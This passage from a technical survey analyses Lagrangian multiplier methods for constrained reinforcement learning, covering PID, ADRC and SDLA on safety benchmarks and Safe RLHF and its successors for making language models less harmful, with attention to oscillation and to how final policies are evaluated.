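| Walker, 400 | 4,334; 410.2 | 3,400; 381.7 | 4,089; 417.8 | Gradient |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 | 2,746; 22.3 | 2,965; 16.8 | PID |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089; 283.8 | 2,940; 315.4 | 3,366; 387.0 | Fixed |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 | 3,387; 27.8 | 3,332; 18.6 | PID |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506.3 | 2,727; 323.5 | 2,204; 376.7 | Gradient |

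No method is consistently best. The gradient update is best in seven of the 16 settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. Average cost exceeds the limit in four settings for the gradient update and in seven for each of the others. The best method for a task often changes with the limit, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at several limits. They choose these from the slope of the curve of best return against permitted cost. In the Circle task, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and barely rises after that, so meeting a limit of 10 means giving up substantial return, while meeting a limit of 150 does not.

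The PID results are weak evidence about proportional control, however, because the gains were tiny. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. With these gains, the proportional term adds only 0.001 to λ for an excess cost of 10, while the multipliers needed for these tasks are mostly between 0.5 and 8. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains hundreds of times larger, even after adjusting for the difference in cost scaling. Because K_P = K_I, this version of PID is also an optimistic update with a step size of 0.0001, apart from smoothing and the projection at zero.

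The integral term was slow as well. All multipliers started at 1. At a limit of 10, the Circle task needs a multiplier of about 1.07, and PID met the limit. The Push, Goal and Button tasks need about 2.24, 4.67 and 7.95, and PID exceeded the limit in all three. If the multiplier changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and reaching the 4.67 needed for Goal requires exceeding the limit by an average of 21 throughout the run. The runs may have been too short for PID to meet the limit on these three tasks.

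Fixing the multiplier λ at its estimated correct value does not ensure that the cost will be close to the limit. Although a fixed λ cannot oscillate, it produced costs between 0.5 and 6.3 on the four velocity tasks with a limit of 25. With a limit of 400, the standard deviation of the cost was between 199 and 428. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses partly to smoothing in their estimate of the correct multiplier. The scalarisation fallacy is another possible explanation, since very different policies can be almost equally good under the same multiplier.

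The scores also do not show how the final policies behaved. Each score is an average over the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million steps, which covers about 87 successive policies. A run whose cost kept swinging between 0 and 50 could therefore score 25. Even after this averaging, costs vary widely between runs. The gradient update's mean cost met the limit in 12 settings, but in ten of those the mean plus one standard deviation exceeded it.

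### PID with larger gains

Two papers from 2026 tested PID as a baseline for newer methods. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used K_P = 0.1, so an excess of 10 adds 1 to λ. They trained PPO with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per method. Each cell below gives the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded 25, then the average cost over all of training. The last column shows their own method.

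| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 90%; 84 | 85%; 69 | 50%; 34 |
| Car, Circle | 47%; 34 | 53%; 31 | 21%; 19 |
| Racecar, Goal | 81%; 54 | 72%; 49 | 47%; 30 |
| Racecar, Push | 58%; 36 | 71%; 50 | 47%; 29 |

The PID multiplier broke the limit more often than the ordinary multiplier on two of the four tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the same gains on every task. Tuning them for each task might have helped, but having to tune three gains per task is itself a drawback.

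PID does much better on HASARD, a benchmark of first-person video-game tasks with 18 combinations of task and difficulty. In the results Yu and colleagues report from archived runs, PID earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier in all 18. It met the cost limit on average in nine, while the ordinary multiplier did so in three. Where PID missed the limit, it exceeded it by at most 5%. Proportional control can clearly help, but controller gains that work on one benchmark may not work on another.

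### ADRC: a moving target

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering, estimates outside influences on a system and cancels them. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the multiplier in two ways. First, the controller's target starts at the policy's current cost and approaches the limit smoothly, so a policy that begins far above the limit does not face a sudden jump in the penalty. Second, an observer estimates every influence on the cost apart from λ, such as the policy's pursuit of reward, and the controller corrects for them.

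The result is a PID controller that measures violation from the moving target instead of the limit. All three gains depend on the observer's speed, which the algorithm resets during training according to how abruptly the cost has been changing. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fast enough observer keeps the cost close to its target in a simplified model where λ directly accelerates or slows the change in cost. The proof does not show that a neural-network policy converges.

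In the table above, ADRC has the fewest unsafe episodes on every task, although its average cost exceeds 25 on three of them. Zhang and colleagues also tested ADRC on the racecar's Goal task with one of its two parts removed. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 33% to 54% or 65%, depending on which part they removed.

Part of ADRC's advantage comes from more conservative control. On the hopper, using TRPO (a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change), 1% of episodes were unsafe with ADRC, compared with 39% with PID. ADRC also had a lower average cost, 12 against 24, and earned 25% less reward. PID with a stricter limit might have achieved something similar, but the paper does not include that comparison.

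ADRC's performance also depends on its settings. In the car's Push task with PPO, 16% of episodes were unsafe when one control gain was set to 0.1, but 86% were when it was set to 1. The figure was 46% for the ordinary multiplier and 67% for PID. Zhang and colleagues describe ADRC as robust to its parameters, which holds for most of the values they tried but not for a gain of 1.

### Structural Dual Adaptation: a multiplier without memory

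Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), the method that Yu and colleagues propose, drops the running total. In every round it computes a new multiplier from the latest batch of episodes. Let R and C be an episode's total reward and total cost, and let ĉ be the batch's average cost. SDLA chooses the λ between 0 and a cap of 10 that minimises

τ log( average of exp((R − λC)/τ) ) + λ(d − ĉ) + λ²/(2β)

The solution, unless it is at zero or the cap, satisfies

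λ = β(ĉ + m − d)

where m is another average of the episodes' costs, one that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. In this formula τ controls that weighting, and β sets how strongly λ responds. If high-reward episodes tend to be the unsafe ones, m is larger than ĉ and the price rises sooner.

When all episodes have the same cost c, the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). With d = 25 and β = 0.1, as in the experiments, the multiplier becomes positive above a cost of 12.5, half the limit, and reaches 1.5 at a cost of 20. Penalizing the policy before it reaches the limit gives it a safety margin. But without an integral term, the cost settles wherever the formula produces the multiplier that the task requires. A task that requires a multiplier of 1.5 would settle at 20, and one that requires 4 would settle at 32.5, above the limit. Yu and colleagues show that one particular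 β makes the settled policy exactly optimal, but calculating it requires knowing the optimal multiplier.

They also prove a last-iterate result for tabular policies with an entropy term, assuming that episodes can start in every state. If β is small enough, the policy and multiplier converge to a single equilibrium, but a small β also weakens the guarantee on how far that equilibrium can exceed the limit. Choosing τ in RPG-PD involves the same trade-off. The theorem does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

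On five velocity tasks with five seeds each, PPO with SDLA had an average cost between 14 and 20, always below the limit of 25. It earned more than PPO-Lag, which uses the ordinary multiplier, on four tasks and almost the same on the fifth. Yu and colleagues also went through the complete training logs for two of the tasks:

| Measure | Ant, PPO-Lag | Ant, SDLA | Walker, PPO-Lag | Walker, SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
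| Share of updates above the limit | 38.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Average excess over all updates | 3.25 | 0.18 | 4.90 | 1.41 |
| Share of updates that cross the limit | 5.2% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 4.0% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the typical size of a violation. It falls from about 8.4 to 2.7 for the ant, but only from about 11.7 to 10.8 for the walker, so SDLA made the walker's violations less frequent but not much smaller.

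Yu and colleagues tested whether the early penalty alone explains the improvement by building a version that centres the formula on d/2 instead of using the batch's average cost. This version starts to penalise at the same point, but it exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on the ant, compared with 6.7% for SDLA. Responding to the current average therefore seems to help, although the comparison is not quite even because SDLA also settled at a lower cost, 19.7 compared with 25.5.

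On HASARD, SDLA met the average cost limit in all 18 settings. In one easy setting, it earned a reward of 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID and 9.7 for PPO without any constraint. A constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so better cost control cannot fully explain SDLA's higher reward. The penalty may have steered the policy away from a poor strategy, or the new runs may have differed in some other way from the archived baselines. Yu and colleagues did not test PID on the velocity tasks.

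### Measuring the final policy

The most direct way to measure last-iterate behaviour is to freeze the policy at a stopping time chosen in advance and run it on new episodes. Zhang and colleagues did this for a few methods on two velocity tasks, with three seeds. On the hopper, RCPO, which uses an ordinary multiplier, had an average cost of 23.2 during training, within the limit of 25, but the trained policies had an average cost of 37.5. On the half-cheetah, the average cost of PDO, another Lagrangian method, fell from 22.2 in training to 5.8 afterwards. In both cases, the training average was a poor estimate of the final policy's cost. Oscillation may have caused these differences, as may the inclusion of early policies in the training average, since those policies have hardly learned to move and so behave differently.

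A single frozen policy may also look safe only because training stopped at a lucky moment. Engineers can check this by saving perhaps 100 checkpoints from the last part of training and testing each one. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and one run stays at a cost of 24 while another alternates between 4 and 44. Both average 24, but the first run never exceeds the limit, while half of the second run's checkpoints exceed it by 19. The share of checkpoints over the limit shows how likely an arbitrary stopping time is to give an unsafe policy, and the largest excess shows how unsafe that policy could be.

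Each checkpoint needs enough test episodes to distinguish real violations from sampling noise. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5.6. A steady policy with a true cost exactly at the limit of 25 would appear to break the limit about half the time. With 400 episodes the standard error falls to 1.25, and counting only averages above, say, 28 as violations would avoid most false alarms.

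Zhang and colleagues report the share of unsafe episodes, but this does not measure whether a policy satisfies the constraint, which limits only expected cost. PPO with PID on the hopper had an average cost of 23.9 over training, although 40% of episodes had costs above 25. For applications where every episode must stay within the limit, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) changes the problem by adding the remaining cost budget to the policy's observations and giving a large penalty once the budget runs out.

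Results should also be reported separately for each seed, because averaging over seeds can hide oscillation, as it did in the ReLOAD experiments. Even if the final policies from ten seeds are all safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

The multiplier's curve cannot replace these measurements. On the ant, SDLA's multiplier changed more than eleven times as much per update as PPO-Lag's, yet SDLA's policy broke the limit far less often. A smooth multiplier can accompany an unsteady policy, so the multiplier curve from Safe RLHF does not by itself show whether the policy was steady.

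## Safe RLHF: Lagrangian harmlessness training of a language model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Peking University, used the Lagrangian method to make a chatbot less harmful. It started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model, and added a cost model, a limit on the cost model's average score, and a Lagrange multiplier.

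### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose the better of two responses overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each response as safe or harmful, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

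The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), its training treats

σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) as the probability that response y is more harmful than y′, and

σ(c(x, y)) as the probability that y is harmful.

The second line makes zero the boundary between harmful responses, which should score above it, and harmless ones, which should score below. Rankings alone cannot set this boundary, because adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every difference unchanged.

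Dai and colleagues first state the constraint as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response that the model can generate. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small, so it can hardly meet that condition exactly. They replace it with a limit on the expected cost, J_C(π) = E[c(x, y)] ≤ d. (Their own d has the opposite sign.)

### The policy step

The method estimates the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C of every token (a word or part of a word). PPO then trains the policy on

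(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Safe RLHF writes this as two PPO losses combined with the same weights, which is equivalent as long as the policy stays within PPO's clipping range.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1. Each gets half the weight when λ = 1, and cost gets 80% when λ = 4. The training signal therefore stays about the same size as λ grows. Without the division, a large penalty would outweigh the supervised loss on ordinary instruction data, which the policy also trains on.

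Dividing the objective by 1 + λ also affects the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL coefficient β on the reward and half on the cost, so the penalty's weight after the division is always β/2. Relative to the undivided objective r − λc, its weight is (β/2)(1 + λ), which equals β at λ = 1 and rises with λ. Ignoring the supervised loss, a run that converges has therefore solved a constrained problem whose KL penalty depends on the final value of λ.

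### A multiplier that speeds up as it grows

Write g_k for the violation J_C(π_k) − d at update k. The multiplier's rule is

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + αλ_k g_k

This is a gradient step on ln λ, which keeps λ above zero. Undoing the logarithm gives

λ_{k+1} = λ_k exp(αλ_k g_k) ≈ λ_k + αλ_k² g_k

so the effective step size grows roughly with the square of λ. With α = 0.1 and a violation of 0.5, one update raises λ by about 0.05 if it starts at 1 and by about 0.89 if it starts at 4.

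If the violation stays at 0.5, λ climbs from 1 to 1.9 in ten updates, to 16 in twenty and to 188 in twenty-two. Under the ordinary additive rule, λ would reach 2.1 after twenty-two updates. Dai and colleagues used smaller learning rates, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later, but violations can also be much larger than 0.5. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the released cost model to measure their starting model's average cost as 6.24. If the cost stayed there, λ would pass 100 on the 18th update even with α = 0.01.

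Dividing by 1 + λ softens the effect on the policy. In the first example, the rises of 0.05 and 0.89 increase the cost's share of the objective by 1.25 and 3.0 percentage points, so the second rise has 2.4 times the effect of the first rather than 17 times.

A very large λ is still dangerous because it can collapse. Suppose λ has reached 188 and the policy then moves to 0.5 below the limit. A single update with α = 0.1 cuts λ to about 0.016. If the policy then exceeds the limit by 0.5 again, bringing λ back to 1 takes more than 1,200 updates, because the rule changes λ more slowly the smaller it is. A cap on λ prevents this. When Peng and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on another model, they kept λ between 1 and 80.

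The logarithm also changes what an engineer can infer from the multiplier's curve. Since exp(−z) is at least 1 − z, the rule implies

(1/T) Σ g_k ≥ (1/λ_0 − 1/λ_T) / (αT)

If the multiplier returns to its starting value under the additive rule, the average measured cost was at or below the limit. If it does so under the logarithmic rule with no cap, the average was at or above the limit, usually by a small amount, about α/2 times the average of λg². This excess is about 0.18 when α = 0.04, λ is near 1 and violations swing between −3 and 3.

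### Delay from the moving average

Dai and colleagues estimate the violation from a moving average of the cost model's scores. Averaging over five equal batches, for example, cuts the sampling noise by more than half, but the average reflects the policy from about two updates earlier. When the policy comes back within the limit, harmful responses from earlier batches are still in the average, so λ keeps rising and the policy overshoots.

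In the bridge problem, with additive, alternating updates and a step size of 0.1, the policy and multiplier circle the saddle point at a constant distance. If the multiplier responds to the average of the last five costs, the distance grows by about 85% per turn. A KL penalty counteracts this growth, but a longer average requires a stronger penalty or a smaller multiplier step.

The order of updates can add to the delay. Dai and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier simultaneously in their equations, although they call the updates alternating. The new policy depends on the old multiplier, and the new multiplier depends on the old policy's cost. Simultaneous updates spiral outward in the bridge problem even without a moving average.

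### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that often gave harmful answers and was already dated by the end of 2023. They ran the whole procedure three times and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
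| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier's learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also preferred Beaver-v3 for helpfulness, by 364 Elo points.

The whole procedure produced these gains. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. Each round also had new labels and new reward and cost models, and the second had a stricter limit. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference policy for the KL penalty, so the three models could drift much further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have allowed.

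In a narrower test, Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. They report that the two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and that weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF.

Despite that result, a good fixed weight might still have existed. With a fixed KL penalty, the constrained optimum is also the best policy for one particular multiplier, so a fixed weight at that value should do equally well if training reaches the optimum. None of the seven weights tested was between 2 and 5, where that value may lie. The fixed-weight objective, as written in the paper, also lacks the division by 1 + λ, so the runs may have differed in the strength of the KL penalty and the supervised loss too.

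### One curve and three final models

The paper plots the multiplier λ for the first round only, together with the moving average of cost. Dai and colleagues interpret the curve as showing that λ shrinks once the model satisfies the constraint, which avoids pushing harmlessness too far. The update rule should behave this way, but λ also falls during part of every oscillation. The moving average smooths out cost swings shorter than its window, and without plots of λ for the second and third rounds, readers can't tell whether it behaved the same way in them.

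Peng and colleagues' measurements of the released Beaver-v1 suggest that the first round of training may not have converged. The model's average cost was −12.50, below that round's limit of 0, and its average reward was 0.71 lower than Alpaca-7B's. The logarithmic rule keeps λ positive, so λ can stay constant only when the measured cost equals the limit. Either λ was still falling when training ended, or the test differed considerably from training.

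The theorems in the earlier sections do not cover the Beaver models, because none of them analyses PPO with this logarithmic rule and a moving average. The evidence for the models' safety comes from direct measurements of the final model in each round. These measurements cannot show whether stopping training a little earlier or later would have given a similar result.

### What the expected cost leaves out

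Releasing one model removes the average over training steps, but the constraint still averages over prompts and over the model's possible responses to each prompt. Suppose nine of ten answers to a dangerous question are refusals with a cost of −10, and the tenth gives instructions and has a cost of 20. The average cost is −7, which meets even the stricter limit of −3.

A limit on the average score only weakly limits how often harm occurs. If no response can score below −20, an average of −3 guarantees only that at least 15% of responses are safe, because the other 85% could all be harmful, with scores just above zero.

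Dai and colleagues plotted reward and cost for answers generated by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. During training, the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so the plots can miss a harmful answer that the model would give in one of every ten samples.

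Peng and colleagues call the offsetting of harmful answers by safe ones "safety compensation". Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the average cost with

E[ max(0, c(x, y)) ]

RePO sets negative values to zero for each response, whereas strong violation does this for each training iterate. A refusal with a cost of −10 therefore counts as zero under RePO and cannot offset a harmful answer elsewhere.

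The table gives the average cost on held-out prompts and the share of responses with a cost of at most zero. The last column shows GPT-4o's safety judgments on a separate set of mostly unsafe or controversial requests.

| Model | Average cost | Cost at most 0 | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Beaver-v1 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
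| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| The same with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| The same with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Beaver-v1 is well within its limit on average harmfulness, yet more than 9% of its responses score as harmful. Llama 3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF also meets the limit easily, but 23% of its responses are harmful. Models trained with RePO do better than their Safe RLHF counterparts on every safety measure in the table and have higher average reward.

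RePO's multiplier λ can only rise, because the rectified cost is never negative. As long as some responses remain harmful, λ climbs towards its cap, which was 15 in the Alpaca-7B runs, so a long run ends with a fixed penalty. This removes the oscillation that a rising and falling multiplier can cause, but it makes the final balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depend on the chosen cap.

### Testing the model that training returns

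Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the expected-cost limit but add a test of the finished model. Their method, HC-RLHF, works in three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts.
2. Train a model on the rest, using a multiplier and a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average.
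3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's expected cost on the reserved prompts. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return no model.

The probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit is then at most a chosen δ. This guarantee applies to the final policy, even if training does not converge. If the multiplier oscillates and training stops at an unsafe policy, the test will probably reject it. With 4,000 reserved prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the measured average only has to be about 0.2 below the limit to pass.

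Engineers can't keep testing checkpoints until one passes, though. If they tested 20 unsafe checkpoints on fresh data, each with a 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed. They would need a much smaller δ for each test.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures. At the 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, only just below the promised 10%. In another experiment, with one run per method at each limit, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

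The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the reserved ones and that the cost model measures harm correctly. The second assumption is a particular problem because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on harm rankings without safety labels, so a score of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. A model can therefore pass with high confidence even though it is unclear how much harm the limit allows.

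### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's costs with the reference model's from the mildest response to the most harmful. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. The new model dominates the reference if its Q(q) is no higher at any q, which would rule out a lower average with a worse tail. Their method, RAD, does not require full dominance. It requires

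∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

The integral counts places where the new model is worse as zero, so they don't reduce the total. Suppose the safer half of responses improves by 20 and the more harmful half gets worse by 5. The integral is 10, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10, even though the worst responses have become more harmful and the average cost has fallen by only 7.5. The drop in average cost never exceeds the integral, so any model whose average cost is at least κ below the reference model's also satisfies RAD's constraint. In this basic form, the constraint is therefore weaker than requiring the average cost to fall by κ.

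RAD can also give more weight to the most harmful responses, and the experiments suggest that this weighting is what improves safety. On a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe according to the cost model, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights. Counting only the most harmful responses raised RAD's figure to 97% but made the model somewhat less helpful, while three smoother weightings reached 96% with helpfulness similar to Safe RLHF's. This cost model, too, learned only from rankings, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating absolute rates of harm. RAD still adjusts a multiplier during training, so it does not by itself prevent oscillation.

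### Images and a capped multiplier

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They found that plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so they used an additive update and kept λ between zero and a cap.

Ji and colleagues describe the training curve in more detail than the original paper does. λ quickly rose to its cap and stayed there while the share of unsafe responses fell. λ, reward and cost then oscillated, with the cost close to the limit. Finally, reward and cost levelled off and λ declined to zero, which Ji and colleagues interpret as convergence. If λ stays at zero, the policy is training for reward alone, so a cost that remains below the limit means that the constraint no longer matters. But λ also falls to zero during a large oscillation, while the cost is below the limit. Continuing the run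 at λ = 0 and watching whether the cost rises again would show whether training had converged or was still oscillating.

Whatever the starting value of λ, GPT-4o preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model to the original about 70% of the time for both helpfulness and safety. When Ji and colleagues kept λ fixed instead, the results varied widely, and extreme values produced gibberish. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns, however, that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

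On the paper's own test set, one model trained with Safe RLHF-V was safer than its starting point 58% of the time and more helpful 77% of the time. Training the same model for safety alone raised the safety figure to 96%. Safe RLHF-V gives up much of that possible safety gain for helpfulness, as a constrained method is supposed to, so the result depends heavily on where the engineers set the limit.

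Other researchers have kept the expected-cost constraint but changed how they set the weight on cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate one multiplier for a model whose parameters stay frozen.

### Use by developers

The Beaver and Safe RLHF-V models are public research models, and the papers that introduced them document the use of a multiplier in training.

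The same literature describes larger developers' methods only second-hand. The HC-RLHF paper cites three works from 2022 to 2024, including Meta's report on Llama 2, as examples of combining two reward models' scores heuristically. It also lists Llama 2 among the systems that use the safety model as a constraint, while Dai and colleagues say its approach requires adjusting the weights by hand. None of these descriptions mentions a multiplier that rises and falls with measured violation. They cover a few older systems and do not establish whether any company has used a Lagrangian constraint in a commercial chatbot.

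## Experiments with alternatives on language models

In Safe RLHF, the multiplier changes throughout training, and no theorem applies to the policy that training returns. Researchers have tried several alternatives on language models. One adds a prediction to each update. Others compute the multiplier before training the policy, replace it with a fixed penalty, or apply the multiplier only at inference, without changing the model's weights.

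### Optimistic training

Li and colleagues, whose two-response example appeared earlier, prove a last-iterate theorem for an optimistic method and test the method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Like OPG-PD, it keeps a predicted pair (π_t, λ_t) and a corrected pair (π̂_t, λ̂_t). Each policy step maximises reward minus priced cost, less two KL charges: one with weight β for leaving the reference policy, and one with weight a for leaving the last corrected policy. The solution blends the two policies and then tilts the result towards high scores:

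π_t(y|x) ∝ π̂_t(y|x)^(a/(a+β)) · π_ref(y|x)^(β/(a+β)) · exp((r(x, y) − λ_{t−1}c(x, y))/(a + β))

The corrected policy π̂_{t+1} comes from the same formula with λ_t in place of λ_{t−1}. A larger a means a smaller step.

The theorem assumes the Slater condition, scores no larger than R in size, and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of at least p_min. With small enough steps,

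E_x[KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂_t)] + ‖λ⋆ − λ̂_t‖² ≤ Mρ^(t−1)

for some constants M and ρ < 1. The corrected policy itself therefore approaches the optimum at a linear rate, with no averaging.

Convergence can still be slow. For m constraints, Li and colleagues suggest a = 3R√m. In their proof, the KL penalty shrinks the policy's distance by a factor of a/(a + β) per round. With one constraint, R = 10 and β = 0.1, that factor is 30/30.1, so the distance halves in about 210 rounds. The theorem also requires a unique optimal multiplier, which its assumptions do not guarantee. If two constraints are identical, for example, every pair of multipliers with the right sum is optimal, and the method can't converge to all of them.

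For neural networks the guarantee weakens to convergence into a neighbourhood of the optimum. Suppose each update misses its ideal parameters by ε on average. The distance then stops shrinking at a level proportional to an error term that includes

(a + β)(1 + 1/p_min) · Cε/p_min

where C bounds how fast the log-probabilities change with the parameters. For small p_min this grows as 1/p_min², and p_min is the probability of the least likely complete response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, some ten-token response has a probability of at most 32,000^(−10), or about 10⁻⁴⁵. The term then multiplies ε by about 10⁹⁰. Li and colleagues point out that larger batches make ε smaller, but no batch can offset a factor of that size. Their proof also treats the set of policies that the network can express as convex, while their assumptions make only the set of parameters convex. So the theorem is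 informative about a table of response probabilities and says almost nothing about a language model.

### The 7-billion-parameter run

The experiment starts from the same Alpaca-7B reproduction as Safe RLHF and uses the released Beaver-v1 reward and cost models. The dataset has about 27,000 training and 3,000 test prompts. According to Li and colleagues, the optimistic run settled on policies that met the constraint with competitive reward, while the plain primal-dual run ended with worse safety. On the test prompts, the optimistic model scored better on both helpfulness and safety.

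The step sizes favour this result. Li and colleagues chose aggressive ones to put the plain method in an unstable regime, setting the multiplier's learning rate to 0.5, whereas the three Beaver models used 0.01 to 0.04. The comparison shows that optimism tolerates larger steps, which has some practical value because engineers don't know in advance which steps are safe. But the experiment includes no plain multiplier with a well-chosen step, so it does not show that optimism would beat one.

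The code also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. The theorem's method predicts both the policy and the multiplier. In the experiment, ordinary PPO trains the policy, and only the multiplier's update is optimistic: it applies 2g_t − g_{t−1} to ln λ, where g_t is the current gradient. If g_t is simply the measured violation, adding up the rounds gives

λ_{T+1} = λ_0 · exp(0.5 Σ g_t + 0.5 g_T)

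As with the ordinary multiplier, this is proportional-integral (PI) control, but it acts on ln λ. A current violation of 2 multiplies λ by an extra factor of e, about 2.7. The 7-billion-parameter run is therefore better read as a test of PI control than of the theorem.

Another weakness of the scores is that the same reward and cost models were used to train the policy and to grade its final answers. If the policy learned to exploit an error in the cost model, the same error would raise its safety score on the test prompts.

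### Computing the multiplier before training

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) compute the optimal multiplier first and then train the model once with that multiplier fixed. In earlier theory, dual descent required solving for a new policy at every multiplier. For a language model with a KL penalty, a formula replaces that step.

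Chittepu and colleagues use the same formula in LARA, described below. Its derivation starts from the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty at a fixed λ:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. Take the logarithm of both sides and substitute it into KL(q ‖ π_λ), for any distribution q over responses to x. Rearranging gives

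E_q[r − λc] − β KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(q ‖ π_λ)

The left side is what the policy tries to maximise. The last term on the right is never positive, and it is zero only when q = π_λ, so the best value is β log Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts and adding λd gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λd

The slope of D is d minus the expected cost of π_λ, as in dual descent. Its second derivative is the average variance of the cost under π_λ, divided by β. Variance is never negative, so D is convex, and a simple interval search finds its minimum when there is one constraint.

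In the two-response example, with β = 0.05 and a limit of 0.3,

D(λ) = 0.05 ln(0.3 exp((1 − λ)/0.05) + 0.7) + 0.3λ

The slope of D is −0.24 at λ = 0.95 and 0.16 at λ = 1.05, so the minimum lies between them, at λ = 1. Engineers can find it without training a policy, because every average in D is over the reference model's responses. They can sample and score those responses once, then evaluate D at any number of multipliers.

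The second stage trains a network to imitate π_λ at the chosen multiplier. The formula for π_λ helps here too, because it implies

r(x, y) − λc(x, y) = β log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_λ(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this cancellation to train a model on pairs of responses with an ordinary supervised loss instead of reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues' two algorithms both use pseudo-preferences, which are comparisons that a scoring rule generates in place of human judges. One algorithm uses reward and cost models, and the other uses preference data.

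### When the network falls short of the formula

The multiplier is correct for π_λ, but the company deploys the network, which may differ from π_λ. By the identity above, if the network's objective is δ below the best value, its divergence from π_λ is δ/β. In the two-response example, a policy that gives the risky response 39% of the time is within 0.001 of the best objective at λ = 1, but its cost is 0.39, above the limit of 0.3.

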